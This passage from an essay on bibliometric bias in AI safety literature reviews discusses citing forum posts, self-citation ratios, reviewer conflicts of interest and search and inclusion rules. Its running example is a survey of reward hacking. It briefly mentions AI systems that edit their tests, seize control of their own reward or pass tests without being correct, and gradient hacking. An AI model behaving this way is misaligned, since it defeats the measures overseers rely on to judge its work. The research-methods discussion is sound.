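So they credit the two ideas that began in papers to their original authors and omit gradient hacking, which began in a post. One would expect this if their rule excluded a format more than a group of people. Three ideas are too few to establish a pattern, though, and gradient hacking is a much narrower subject than corrigibility, so they might have left it out of a review of this breadth even if a journal had published it first.

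Reviewers may also credit an idea to a later work. *AI Deception* (2025), an academic survey, introduces the "outer alignment problem", the difficulty of specifying a reward that reflects what people want, and cites a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. The term's counterpart, inner alignment, appeared in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019, so the distinction between the two is older than the cited survey.

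Citing a survey for a definition is fine, and a beginner may find the survey more helpful than the original. But such citations can make it look as though academics came up with an idea they had only summarised. They also make the earlier literature harder to find by snowballing. A reviewer starting from *AI Deception* would have to find the earlier survey, search its references and decide which mattered, whereas a direct citation would have taken one step.

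### Whether forum posts are fit to cite

Academics have good reasons to be careful with forum posts, beyond the lack of formal peer review. Nobody has to answer the objections posted under them. Readers may vote for a post because they already agree with it. The sites also publish very different kinds of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, for example, cites full research posts as well as an entry in "shortform", a format for brief notes.

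Forum texts can change too. In the post on imitation learning, Cohen first wrote that readers needed almost no mathematical background to follow the proofs. He later inserted "most of" before "the proofs" and added a warning about jargon. In the discussion, another participant marked one of their own conclusions as wrong and linked to a correction. To their credit, both left their edits visible, but anyone who had cited the original claim would now be sending readers to a text that says something else.

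Preprints share some of these problems. Researchers upload them without peer review and often revise them. In the abstract posted in 2021, Cohen said that no existing work provided formal guidance on the problem, because earlier researchers had studied only environments that restart. In the 2022 version, Cohen credited those researchers with guidance for environments that restart and claimed novelty only outside them, which is fairer to earlier work. But arXiv keeps numbered versions, so reviewers can specify which one they used.

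Lack of peer review is not a sufficient reason to leave forum posts out of a survey that includes other unreviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used several preprints as seeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an Anthropic web page, a British government discussion paper and a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An organisation's name may reassure readers, but it doesn't show that an independent specialist has checked the work.

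Some academic authors now cite forum material and take simple precautions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives an access date for an Alignment Forum page. The page records a debate among Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) labels one of its references "forum post", so readers know what kind of source it is.

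Navaie goes further and engages with a forum writer's argument. He breaks down a 2021 essay by Alex Flint into four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, companies are deploying AI for profit without coordination, and prudence therefore requires precaution. He finds the essay compelling but says it does not explain how researchers should justify their claims about safety, so he proposes research duties to fill that gap. Academics would normally treat a journal article this way, and readers can judge the argument for themselves. These examples show that academics can cite forum work carefully, but there are too few of them to show how many academics do.

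The best reason to cite forum posts is that some ideas appeared there first or nowhere else. A reviewer who refuses to cite the LessWrong post on gradient hacking must either leave out the term's origin or credit somebody who wrote about it later, and neither makes the review more reliable. An access date and an archived copy would deal with most of the risk that the text will change.

Whether a post is good enough depends mainly on what the reviewer wants it to support. It is good evidence that someone proposed an idea. It can also support an argument that readers can check by following the steps, as they can with Christiano's difficult case. A post without data or code is weak evidence that a training method works, and a peer-reviewed paper without them isn't much better.

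Including forum posts in a systematic review is harder than citing a few of them. The reviewer needs a rule for deciding which of thousands of posts count as research, and a way to judge their quality. Other fields have developed tests for judging quality. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could reasonably have kept forum posts out of their 383 papers and still cited some in their introduction, which refers to books by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, a public statement on extinction risk and the Wikipedia article on AI safety. A few forum posts would have given readers a better idea of the research the search left out.

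## Reviewers who cite their own work

A reviewer can also favour themselves and the people they work with. The obvious sign is a reference list full of the reviewer's own papers, but a good review may have one too. The person best placed to survey reward hacking has probably spent years studying it, and a survey that left out their papers out of modesty would be less useful.

### The own-work share and the own-work ratio

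The own-work share is the number of references that the reviewer wrote or co-wrote, divided by the total number of references. It rises with the amount the reviewer has published on the subject, so a high share does not show that they favoured themselves. A better test compares it with the share that the same person gets from everyone else:

own-work ratio = share in the person's own review ÷ share in other people's reviews of the same topic.

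Suppose a reviewer cites 200 works and wrote 20 of them, or 10%. In other people's reviews of the topic, this reviewer's work makes up 2% of the references, so the ratio of the two shares is 5. A second reviewer's own work also makes up 10% of their references, but it makes up 8% in other people's reviews. Their ratio is 1.25, so there is little reason to object to how often they cite themselves.

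The 2% may rest on very few references. If it comes from a single review in which 3 of 150 references are to this person's work, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 17. With three such reviews, or 9 of 450 references, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 11. The real uncertainty is larger because these intervals assume that each reference is an independent choice.

The ratio can't show why a reviewer chose a paper, and even a ratio that is certainly 5 has innocent explanations. The reviewer may have published most of their papers after the other reviews came out, or their review may cover a narrower subject on which they did most of the work. They may have split one project into eight short papers and cited them all, while other people cite only the main one. Perhaps they took definitions and methods from their own papers because they knew those best. The other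 reviewers may also have all overlooked this reviewer's work.

The ratio can also mix up loyalty to oneself with loyalty to a community. Suppose the reviewer in the first example writes on the forums. Other forum writers give them 4% of their references and academics give them none, which averages 2% if both groups have the same number of references. The reviewer then cites themselves 2.5 times as much as other forum writers cite them, and those writers cite them at twice the overall average. The ratio of 5 is the product of these two factors, but only the 2.5 concerns self-citation. A critic who has already measured the review's community skew would count that skew twice by using the full 5.

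Comparison reviews should not come from the reviewer's co-authors. Later reviews need care, because their authors may have found the reviewer's papers through the first review's references. *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* (Rosenblatt, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a long-term study by Fowler and Aksnes that associated each self-citation with about three additional citations after five years. If self-citation has even part of this effect, reviewers who cite themselves heavily will raise their share in later reviews, and their ratio will look lower than it should.

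### How often researchers cite themselves

Rosenblatt and colleagues examined the reference lists of 100,347 articles published in 63 journals from 2000 to 2020. In the last five years of that period, first authors had helped write 4.0% of the works they cited, last authors 8.2%, and at least one of an article's authors 14.4%. In these fields the first author is usually a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is a professor who oversaw it. The 14.4% figure is a poor standard for a single-author review because it counts citations to the past work of a whole team.

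Much of the variation in how often people cite themselves comes from how much they have published. First authors whose first paper came out ten years earlier cited themselves in about 5% of their references, and those whose first paper came out thirty years earlier did so in more than 10%. In the first ten years of a career, men's rate was 2.98% and women's was 2.24%. But men had published more papers, and once Rosenblatt and colleagues adjusted for this and several other differences across the whole sample, women's rates were slightly higher if anything. Judging by the raw rates alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that men were more inclined to cite themselves, and the own-work ratio is meant to prevent the same mistake with reviewers.

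After the same adjustments, self-citation rates were roughly 6% lower in review articles than in original research for first authors, and 14% lower for last authors. These are relative differences, so a last author's rate of 8% in original research would be about 7% in reviews. Reviewers in this literature do not seem to cite themselves unusually often, although the average could easily hide some who do.

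Other fields have broadly similar rates. Cascarina (2023), in *Self-referencing rates in biological disciplines*, found medians of 8% to 13% across biology and medical journals. He notes that journals often ask peer reviewers to judge whether a manuscript's references are unbiased, but that researchers have not agreed on how much self-citation is excessive. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, put the share at about 20% in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences. (Their abstract swaps these two figures.) They counted only references to indexed works less than ten years older than the citing paper, which probably raised the percentages, because people tend to cite their own recent work.

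Many published self-citation rates measure the share of citations received by a person or paper that come from the same authors, rather than the share of a paper's references that are self-citations. Kherani and Fung (2004) confused the two in a letter to a medical journal. They were responding to a study, co-written by Gami, Montori and Haynes, in which self-citations made up an average of 18% of the citations that a diabetes article received. They pointed out that one of the study's own nine references was a self-citation, and compared this 11% with the 18%. Gami and his co-authors replied that citing their earlier paper had raised that paper's citation count, not the new one's.

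The diabetes study also compared narrative with systematic reviews, which few studies have done. It found no significant difference in self-citation, but the sample contained only 33 reviews, 10 of them systematic. It also measured how often reviewers cited their review in later papers, so it cannot show which kind of reviewer cites more of their own work in the review itself.

Figures for citations received still help to judge how far someone's reputation depends on citing themselves. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) provides data on 100,000 highly cited scientists, with and without self-citations. *Quantitative research assessment* shows how to compare such figures within a subfield, using two invented researchers. The heart researcher's self-citation share of 16% is close to the middle of their subfield,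 while the epidemiologist's 38.3% is in the top 1% of theirs. AI safety reviewers also need to be compared with others in their own subject, since a self-citation share that is normal in a small subfield might be extraordinary in a large one.

### When peer reviewers ask for citations

Some references are in a review because a peer reviewer asked for them, and peer reviewers can recommend their own work. *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review* (Peebles, Scandlyn and Hesp, 2020) covers 932 peer review reports on 373 articles published in *BMC Medicine* in 2017 and 2018. The journal told authors who their peer reviewers were and published the reports.

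In 107 reports (11.5%), the peer reviewer asked for a citation to at least one of their own works. These works made up a third of all the references requested. Authors added 65% of them, compared with 52% of the other works that peer reviewers suggested. Of the 373 articles, 72 ended up citing at least one of the reviewers' own works. Peer reviewers used words such as "our study" in only 15 instances, making their interest clear.

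Peebles and colleagues suspect that authors comply because they know who is asking and want a favourable report. That may happen, but their figures do not show that openness makes it worse. They cite an earlier study of a journal with anonymous peer review, where authors added 70% of the suggested works that reviewers had written themselves. Editors choose reviewers for their expertise, so reviewers' own works may be more relevant than the others they suggest. Peebles and colleagues did not judge relevance, and they looked only at accepted articles, whose authors may have been more willing to make changes.

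In a survey of 220 environmental health researchers, described in *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, 22.7% said a peer reviewer had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work. The rate per report is much lower and varies between journals. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* found self-citations in 6% of reports and lists earlier figures from 3% to 15%.

Requests to add citations can affect measurements of a reviewer's preferences because the added works may come from the reviewer's community or from another one. A survey of AI safety could gain five academic references during peer review and look broader than its author's reading. Forum writers get similar requests after publication, but Krueger's request that the 2022 forum overview include his own group, among others, was visible in the comments.

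### Co-authors, employers and funders

A reviewer can cite few of their own papers and still fill the review with work by close colleagues. To check for this, a critic can group the references by their closest tie to the reviewer and calculate the same ratio for each group. The figures below are invented.

| Closest tie to the reviewer | References | Share | Share in other reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
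| Reviewer's own work | 4 | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Work by a co-author | 36 | 18% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Work by someone with the same employer | 20 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Work with the same funder | 20 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| No known tie | 120 | 60% | 77% | 0.8 |

Work by co-authors and other people at the reviewer's workplace makes up 28% of the references, compared with 11% in other reviews, although nothing in the first row looks unusual.

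Wallace and colleagues used a similar method on more than 2.6 million papers. They first identified self-citations, then references to the citing authors' recent co-authors, then references to those people's co-authors. They compared the results with what random choice from the whole specialty would produce. From 1986 to 1995, biochemistry papers cited recent co-authors 155 times as often as chance would predict, organic chemistry papers 46 times and history papers 20 times. For the co-authors of co-authors, the figures were about 16, 7 and 1.

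The large numbers are weak evidence of favouritism, because most biochemists work on problems unrelated to a given paper. Wallace and colleagues warn that a specialty with many separate topics will therefore have high figures, and that groups who use each other's work are not necessarily trading favours. A critic who compared a survey of reward hacking with surveys of the whole AI safety field would have the same problem.

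More usefully, they found that papers with a strong tendency to cite their own authors were hardly more likely than others to have a similarly strong tendency to cite recent co-authors. So a low share of self-citations doesn't show that a reviewer is independent of their colleagues.

Even a shared employer can be hard to establish. In the comments on Larks's 2021 survey for donors, a reader pointed out that one paper's author had worked on it while interning at CHAI, the Berkeley research centre. Larks had filed the paper under other organisations, although a footnote on its first page gave the CHAI affiliation. A critic should record where people worked when they did the research and decide beforehand whether internships count.

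Financial ties can be just as confusing. Larks first wrote that the advisers to a fund, SFF, were the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic groups. A board member replied that only one person now held both roles, since another adviser had left the board earlier that year. The member added that their taking part in the fund's decisions would be a major conflict of interest, because the charity received a lot of money through it. Larks corrected the text, but a critic who had relied on the original sentence would have recorded ties that no longer existed.

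Funders may affect what reviewers conclude as well as whom they cite. *Reporting of Financial and Non-financial Conflicts of Interest in Systematic Reviews* describes a study of 106 reviews on passive smoking, in which an author's affiliation with the tobacco industry was the only factor associated with concluding that passive smoking was harmless. Sharing a research funder is a much weaker tie than working with an industry that sells the product. If one funder pays for most research on a subject, almost everyone will share it, and the ratio in that row of the table will be close to 1 even for a reviewer who is eager to please the funder.

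### Own-work counts for AI safety reviews

Readers can check an own-work count only if the critic publishes the rule behind it. A simple rule for AI safety reviews would be:

- Count each work in the review's source list once, even if it exists as both a preprint and a journal article.
- Treat a work as the reviewer's own if any author of the review is also an author of the work.
- Report works that the reviewer mentions only in the text separately, including earlier editions of the review.
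- If the reviewer uses a pseudonym, count works published under that name and say so.

Larks's 2021 source list contains 117 works, none under the name Larks, so the own-work share is zero. The text opens by mentioning five earlier editions of the survey. Adding them would raise the share to 5 out of 122, or 4%, but a fair count would also include the other works Larks mentions only in the text, which would lower the share.

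The absence of self-citations is less informative than it seems because Larks is a pseudonym. If Larks had also published research under another name, the list could include it without readers knowing. A survey of organisations for donors also gives its author few opportunities to cite their own research, so we would expect a low share of self-citations whatever Larks's preferences.

For the academic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, the same rule requires two counts, one of its 179 references and one of its sample of 383 papers. Any paper by Gyevnar or Kasirzadeh that the database search found had to match the search terms and pass the exclusion criteria. Its presence in the sample would therefore be weaker evidence of a preference for their own work than a reference in the introduction, where they could cite whatever they liked. The journal's peer reviewers may also have asked for some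 of the references. Larks's zero alone is not enough to establish whether forum reviewers cite themselves less than academic reviewers do, and comparable figures for *AI Safety for Everyone* would extend the evidence to only two reviews.

### Conflicts that a reviewer cannot disclose

For a reviewer like Larks, ties to the organisations under review matter more than self-citation. Larks had held strict views on conflicts of interest and had criticised others for taking them too lightly. By 2021, however, Larks had acquired many conflicts and could not disclose them all individually because of another ethical constraint. Larks therefore told readers to assume a possible conflict with any organisation in the survey.

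One commenter objected that if everything is a conflict of interest, then nothing is. They proposed that Larks label each conflict as either mild or moderate to strong, and leave organisations with no conflict unlabelled. Donors would then know where to be careful without learning the details. Larks agreed that the labels would be much more useful and said that an earlier draft had essentially included them, but the constraint made it difficult to reveal even that a conflict with a particular organisation existed.

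Larks's general warning was honest and better than saying nothing, but donors still could not tell whether a recommended project was a stranger's or a friend's. Graded labels would help, although they depend on the reviewer's own idea of what counts as mild and would not show whether the tie had affected the review. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks reviewers to report how they managed their conflicts, for example by not letting anyone assess the risk of bias in their own study. Larks could not have said publicly which entries someone else had written without hinting at the conflicts.

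Readers can do part of the check without knowing a reviewer's ties, by comparing how much space two reviewers give each organisation and how favourably they describe it. If Larks had praised one organisation far more than other informed reviewers did, a donor could look harder at that entry, whether the reason was friendship or better information.

### Space and headings

Reference counts also don't show how much a reviewer writes about each work. Suppose a reviewer's own papers make up 2% of the references in both their review and other reviews, but take up 15% of the text in theirs and 3% in the others. The ratio is then 1 for references but 5 for text. Placement also matters, because a paper that supplies the opening definition or the only diagram will influence readers more than one in a list of examples.

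The headings can favour the reviewer most of all. For example, a reviewer who studies AI systems that ask for human help when they are unsure might divide a survey of reward hacking into methods that ask for help and methods that do not. The reviewer's own work then defines the first group, and a paper on catching models that edit their tests goes into the second, where its main feature seems to be that it doesn't involve asking for help. The reviewer could cite every relevant paper, describe each one fairly and still leave newcomers thinking that asking for help is the central question.

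Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh adapted their headings from DeepMind's rather than taking them from their own research. In the 2022 forum overview, however, one heading is devoted to John Wentworth, who was training the main author at the time. Wentworth was well known on the forum and might have had a section in anyone's overview. Another reviewer's headings would help to show whether he would have had one without that connection.

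A critic can test whether a reviewer's own work belongs at the centre of a review by giving the same list of works to someone with a different research agenda and asking them to group it without seeing the original headings. If both people put the reviewer's work at the centre, it probably is central to the subject. If the second person treats it as one method among twenty, readers should at least know that the first arrangement was a choice.

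## Rules for where to search and what to include

A lone reviewer can't acquire someone else's reading history, but can decide where to search and what to include before starting. Software engineering offers useful models because its literature is also split between academic papers and the blog posts, talks and company reports where practising engineers put much of what they know.

Kitchenham and Charters published software engineering's standard guidelines for systematic reviews in 2007. Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, notes that these guidelines call for further searches after the main database search, including one for grey literature (work published outside journals and conferences), but that most reviewers stop after the main search. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal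 literature reviews*, extended the guidelines to reviews that use both grey literature and journal and conference papers. Riedel and Deibel describe an early example from AI safety in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). A single author surveying reward hacking could combine these sources into eight rules.

### Defining the topic without either community's vocabulary

The first rule is to define the topic by describing the behavior it covers. For example, an author could write, "This review covers AI systems that score well on a measure people use to train or judge them, by doing something those people did not want." If the author wrote only "This review covers reward hacking," the meaning would depend on the community where the author learned the term.

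A coding model that edits its tests fits this definition, and so does a forum argument about a future system that seizes control of its own reward. The maze agent from Krueger's lab does not fit it, because the agent scored badly after the researchers moved the cheese. A forum writer might have included it out of habit, because forum posts often discuss the two failures together.

The definition still requires judgement about what people wanted, because a game-playing program may win with a trick that its designers didn't intend but are delighted to see. The definition can also cover far more than the author expected. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them scores well for the wrong reason, and academics have written a great deal about such shortcuts. The author could limit the review to systems that take actions, but should say so, because this would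 exclude many academic papers and probably few forum posts.

Reviewers also have to decide whether to include grey literature. Garousi and colleagues offer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the formal literature lacks enough good evidence and whether context matters to the subject. A single yes suggests including grey literature. They admit that the answer about context will almost always be yes in software engineering, so in that field the checklist will hardly ever lead reviewers to exclude it. More usefully, they pass on the advice that reviewers should leave out grey literature when a topic is mature and belongs almost entirely to academics, which is true of the mathematics of formal software verification but not of reward hacking.

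### A table of synonyms

The second rule is to list the terms that each community uses for the same thing. Garousi and colleagues recommend an informal search for synonyms before the real one, along with a look at the field's glossaries. For reward hacking, the table might begin like this:

| What happens | Terms to try in forum archives | Terms to try in academic indexes |
|---|---|---|
| A system scores well in an unwanted way | reward hacking, specification gaming | reward hacking, reward misspecification |
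| A measure becomes less reliable as a system pursues it harder | Goodhart's law, Goodharting | reward model overoptimization |
| A system interferes with the reward itself | wireheading | reward tampering, corrupted reward |
| A program passes its tests without being correct | gaming the tests | overfitting patches |

Many of these terms appear in both literatures, so the reviewer should search for every term everywhere. The last row comes from research on automatic program repair, which uses software to fix bugs in other software. Researchers there use the term "overfitting patch" for a change that passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug. Someone who knows reward hacking only from AI safety could easily miss their work.

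Even careful searchers can miss a paper if their search terms leave out a synonym. Wohlin describes a review of how software teams in different countries work together. The database search missed a relevant paper because the paper used the phrase "cross-continent" development, and the reviewers found it only by following references.

Adding synonyms also brings in irrelevant results. In August 2021, Gøtzsche searched the titles of medical articles for two names for the same bias. All 21 articles with "citation bias" in the title were relevant, but only 4 of the 16 with "reference bias" were. Most of the others were about unrelated things such as reference genomes. Searching for "Goodhart's law" would also bring in papers on economics and school testing. Requiring an AI term as well would remove much of this, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search, which required one, would have missed the paper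 on imitation learning by Cohen and colleagues.

The reviewer can test the table by setting aside ten relevant works they already know from each community and then running the search. If the search finds, say, nine of the academic works but only four of the forum works, the table probably lacks forum terms. The test cannot reveal terms that appear only in works the reviewer has never seen, so it helps to ask someone from the other community to choose that community's ten works.

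### Searching each archive separately

The third rule is to search several archives and keep a record for each, because academic databases do not index grey literature and reviewers tend to search only where they usually read. The reviewer of reward hacking would search Scopus or Web of Science for journal and conference papers, arXiv for preprints, and LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum for posts. For each search, they would record the date, the exact terms, the number of results and how many they read.

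A single search method can miss many relevant papers, even within academic literature. Wohlin gives the example of a team led by Kitchenham that searched by hand for systematic reviews in software engineering and found 20. When the team repeated the study with an automated database search, it found another 33.

A reviewer can usually read everything that a well-designed database search returns, but a web search may return far too much. Garousi and colleagues describe a review on which software tests to automate, where Google returned 1,330,000 results. The reviewers read the first 100 and continued only if the last page still contained something relevant. Garousi and colleagues also suggest stopping when new sources add no new ideas, or when the reviewer has extracted all the evidence.

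A reviewer who stops searching when no new ideas appear should apply this rule to each archive separately, since repetition on the forums shows little about what is in Scopus. Reading a fixed number of results from each archive can leave coverage uneven, because the first 100 might include every relevant post on a small forum but only a twentieth of the relevant papers in a large index.

Search engines also tend to put popular pages first, so a reviewer who reads only the top results is likely to miss less popular work. Sorting by date and reading some results from every year would reduce this effect, but the search would still miss posts that use none of the terms in the table.

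### Seeds from both communities

A reviewer can find some of those works by following references. The fourth rule is to start from a seed set that includes both communities. Wohlin considers this particularly important when groups of papers may not cite each other. He also wants seeds from several publishers, years and authors.

For reward hacking, the reviewer could start with five forum posts and five academic works, with the academic works spread across game-playing agents, language models and program repair. Choosing them from search results rather than memory makes it harder to fill the academic half with familiar names. The reviewer should check authors as well as venues, because five conference papers by forum regulars would come from the same community as the forum posts.

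Wohlin tested his snowballing method by repeating an earlier review of how companies estimate the cost of software. He started with 3 papers and found 7 more in the first round, 1 in the second and none in the third. He ended with the same 11 papers as the earlier reviewers, but the test was easy because the papers cited one another so thoroughly that any one of them would have led to the rest. Wohlin had also read the earlier review and remembered roughly how many papers to expect. His result supports snowballing within a connected literature but gives little evidence about whether it can cross between two separate ones.

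Wohlin suggests checking for gaps by drawing a grid of which papers cite which. Many blanks are a sign that some papers are missing. But he warns that the grid won't reveal an independent cluster of papers, because papers the reviewer never found don't appear in it. A forum writer's grid could be nearly full and still contain no research on program repair.

Later works that cite a seed are also harder to find when the seed is a forum post. Wohlin uses Google Scholar for this, but Riedel and Deibel point out that forum posts do not collect citations there. Garousi and colleagues suggest looking for backlinks, the web pages that link to a given page. The page for Riedel and Deibel's post lists later forum posts that link to it, including one by Kirchner and colleagues. A reviewer who used only Google Scholar would find later works for the academic seeds but few or none for the forum seeds,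 which would undo much of the balance.

### Merging versions of the same work

The fifth rule is to keep one record for each work, with links to every version. A research team might summarise an experiment on reward hacking in a forum post, upload the full paper to arXiv and publish it at a conference six months later. Without this rule, a reviewer who searches all three archives could count the experiment three times, and teams that publish in several places would seem to have done more research than teams that publish once.

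Every work in the record needs to be dated by the same rule. Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by first appearance and published articles by publication, so a preprint's date changed once it was published. They give the example of "Cheating Death in Damascus", which was available by 2017 but counted as 2020 work in their database. They recognised that this makes recent years look more productive, but thought it would take too long to look up when every preprint first appeared. A reviewer with 200 works on reward hacking could look up those dates.

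Merging versions of a work can also hide differences between them. The forum discussion of Cohen's imitation learning result explained why a harmful model might choose when to go wrong, and the journal paper did not. In such a case, the reviewer should count the work once but cite both versions. A series of ten posts that develops one argument is harder to classify, because the author may have changed their mind partway through. The reviewer could count the series as one work and note which post contains the final argument.

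### Riedel and Deibel's criteria

The sixth rule is to apply the same relevance test to every venue. Riedel and Deibel published an early version of such a test with their database in December 2020. They wanted to help donors compare organisations and give others a basis for future reviews. The database covers research on the safety of transformative AI, which roughly means AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

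To enter the database, a work had to be motivated by this problem, contain substantial information about it, cover safety as well as what AI can do, and be written for researchers. Riedel and Deibel did not require peer review. Their bar for quality was low enough that anything on arXiv would pass, but they accepted blog and forum posts only if these had become notable in the community, a judgement they called inevitably subjective.

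The database had about 930 items. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with some focus on safety, which made up about 360 of the items. They asked the organisations for missing works, and almost all replied. They could not do the same for researchers without a connection to these organisations. They generally found those researchers' papers through earlier reviews and other literature, and left those papers out of their analysis because they considered this process too unreliable.

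Coverage of forum posts was also patchy. The database had 358 web items, including 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. Riedel called the selection of web items "pretty random".

These limits could change what a reader concluded about the field. Among the 17 organisations, the number of technical safety papers fell by almost a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. A donor who saw only those figures might have thought that technical research was shrinking at that rate. When papers from everyone were counted, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82. Including blog posts turned it into a rise, from 125 to 161, although Riedel and Deibel warn that a post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper. They couldn't explain the fall among the 17 organisations and advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from it.

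### One relevance test for every venue

The motivation test is the most debatable of Riedel and Deibel's criteria. They excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. Their reasons were sensible. A search for mentions of transformative AI would miss papers whose authors avoid the topic for the sake of appearances, and including everything relevant would have brought in every paper on adversarial examples.

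Reviewers can judge motivation much more easily for people they know. A forum writer may know that a certain professor worries about extreme risks, and so treat that professor's dry paper on scoring errors as safety work. The same writer would probably exclude an equally useful paper by a stranger. Reviewers include forum posts about safety almost automatically, because the posters say why they care.

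A survey of reward hacking does not need this test. The reviewer could ask two questions about every work:

- Does it describe, explain, measure or prevent the behaviour in the scope definition?
- Does it add a result, method, argument or example that a reader could use?

The review would include a conference paper on an agent that exploits a bug in a game's scoring, whether or not the paper mentions safety. It would also include a forum post that has no experiment but explains why a better-trained judge might be easier to fool. It would exclude a paper that mentions reward hacking only once, in its introduction, and a post that only announces a reading group.

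This rule stops the reviewer from demanding more of unfamiliar work. It will also let in more works than a motivation test would, perhaps too many for one person to review. If so, the reviewer should narrow the scope for every community, for example by covering only language models, rather than add a condition that only one community is likely to meet. The second question is still a matter of taste, since people usually see what a work adds more easily when they know the debate it belongs to.

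### Quality tests for each kind of source

The seventh rule is to check quality in a way that suits the source. Garousi and colleagues provide a 20-item checklist for grey literature that covers the author's standing, the method, objectivity, the date, links to related sources, novelty, impact and the type of outlet. Most items score one point or zero, and they suggest a reviewer could include sources with a total above 10.

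In a trial of the checklist, five sources about automating software tests scored 13, 19, 16, 15.5 and 12, and all five would pass. The blog post scored 13 despite getting no points for its outlet, one more than an undergraduate thesis that got full marks for its outlet. So a blog's low outlet score doesn't decide the result on its own.

Some of the items would still favour well-connected authors. A source gains points if a reputable organisation published it, if the author belongs to such an organisation, and if the author's job title suggests expertise. A pseudonymous LessWrong post making an argument about reward hacking could earn up to four more points if the same text appeared as a white paper on a leading laboratory's website under an employee's name.

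The impact item combines citations, links, shares, comments and page views. Garousi and colleagues acknowledge that spam can inflate comment counts. On a forum, a long comment thread may also mean that readers found a serious mistake. The outlet tiers are uncertain too, since presentations are in the middle tier in one table and the bottom tier in another. Garousi and colleagues had not seen such a comprehensive checklist used in any software engineering review, including their example review, so nobody had shown that it improves a finished review.

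For reward hacking, it would be better to drop the points for employer and outlet and check what each work claims. An experiment should measure the result that people wanted separately from the score, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the system cheated. This applies equally to a conference paper and a forum post. The reviewer can then add a check for the particular venue:

| Source | Additional check |
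|---|---|
| Conference or journal paper | Has anyone repeated the result or found an error since publication? |
| Preprint | Which version is this, and did later versions change the claim? |
| Forum post | Do the comments contain an objection that the author has not answered? |
| Company report | Does the company benefit if readers believe the result? |

The reviewer should also save a copy of every web page they use. One of the five sources that Garousi and colleagues scored was no longer at its web address when they did the analysis.

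These checks depend on how well the reviewer understands the work. A forum writer may not notice that an experiment lacks an obvious comparison, and a machine learning professor may mistake an old argument for a new one. If the reviewer records the reason for each judgement, a specialist can at least correct it.

### Three simpler rules and whom they favour

Reading and judging every work takes a long time, so a reviewer may prefer a shortcut, such as accepting only peer-reviewed work, excluding forum posts with too few votes, or taking a fixed number of works from each community.

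Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 300 relevant works on reward hacking after merging. Academics wrote 180, of which 120 have passed peer review and 60 are preprints. Forum writers wrote the other 120, of which 20 have passed peer review and 100 are forum posts. Thirty of the posts have at least 50 votes.

| Rule | Academic works included | Forum writers' works included | Forum writers' share |
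|---|---|---|---|
| Include all relevant works | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| Include only peer-reviewed works | 120 | 20 | 14% |
| Require 50 votes for forum posts | 180 | 50 | 22% |
| Include 60 works from each community | 60 | 60 | 50% |

A peer-review rule like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's favours academics, and also forum writers with the time and support to turn their posts into papers. It works against the newest research in both communities, because peer review often takes months. The rule is easy for others to check. It may suit a reviewer who wants to know what has passed formal scrutiny, but it does not suit one who wants to describe everything people have thought about reward hacking.

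A vote threshold favours well-known forum writers and conclusions that forum readers already like. It also favours academics, whose papers don't have to pass a similar popularity test. Posts from years when a forum had more readers will pass more easily. On GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong posts, Larks's 2020 survey for donors has 137 points, while the EA Forum copy of Riedel and Deibel's post has 61. A threshold of 100 would keep the survey and drop Riedel and Deibel's post, the one that states its inclusion criteria. Riedel thought vote and comment data would help find the most notable posts. Votes are a reasonable way to decide what to read first, if the reviewer also reads a random sample of the posts with few votes.

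A fixed quota favours the smaller community. In the example, a forum writer's work has a one-in-two chance of inclusion, compared with one in three for an academic's. If one community has only 20 good works, the reviewer must fill the remaining places with weak ones or leave them empty. A quota also makes the reference list useless for measuring skew, because the reviewer chose each community's share in advance. Equal numbers do much less harm in a seed set, because they affect where the reviewer starts looking but not what the review finally includes.

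### Publishing the exclusions

The last rule is to publish a list of excluded works with the reason for each. Riedel and Deibel did part of this. When they rejected a work they had imported from an earlier review, they kept it under the tag "NotSafety", and they gave borderline works a separate tag so that someone could reconsider them. Readers could see that the pair knew about a rejected paper, but a tag doesn't explain why they rejected it.

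The reviewer need not list every irrelevant search result. It is enough to list works that looked relevant from the title and abstract but failed a later test. For reward hacking, part of the list might look like this:

| Excluded work | Reason |
|---|---|
| A paper on the maze agent that went to the wrong corner | The agent did not score well |
| A forum post titled "Reward hacking" about writers who chase votes | It concerns people, not AI systems |
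| A paper on attackers who feed false rewards to a learning system | An outsider changes the reward, and the system does not exploit it |
| A preprint on a new training method | It reports the score but not the result that people wanted |
| A forum post summarising three included papers | It adds no result, method, argument or example |

The Dutch systematic review shows why such a list matters. It missed both Gøtzsche's 1987 paper and the study of asthma reviews he co-wrote with Schmidt, although both had "reference bias" in their titles.

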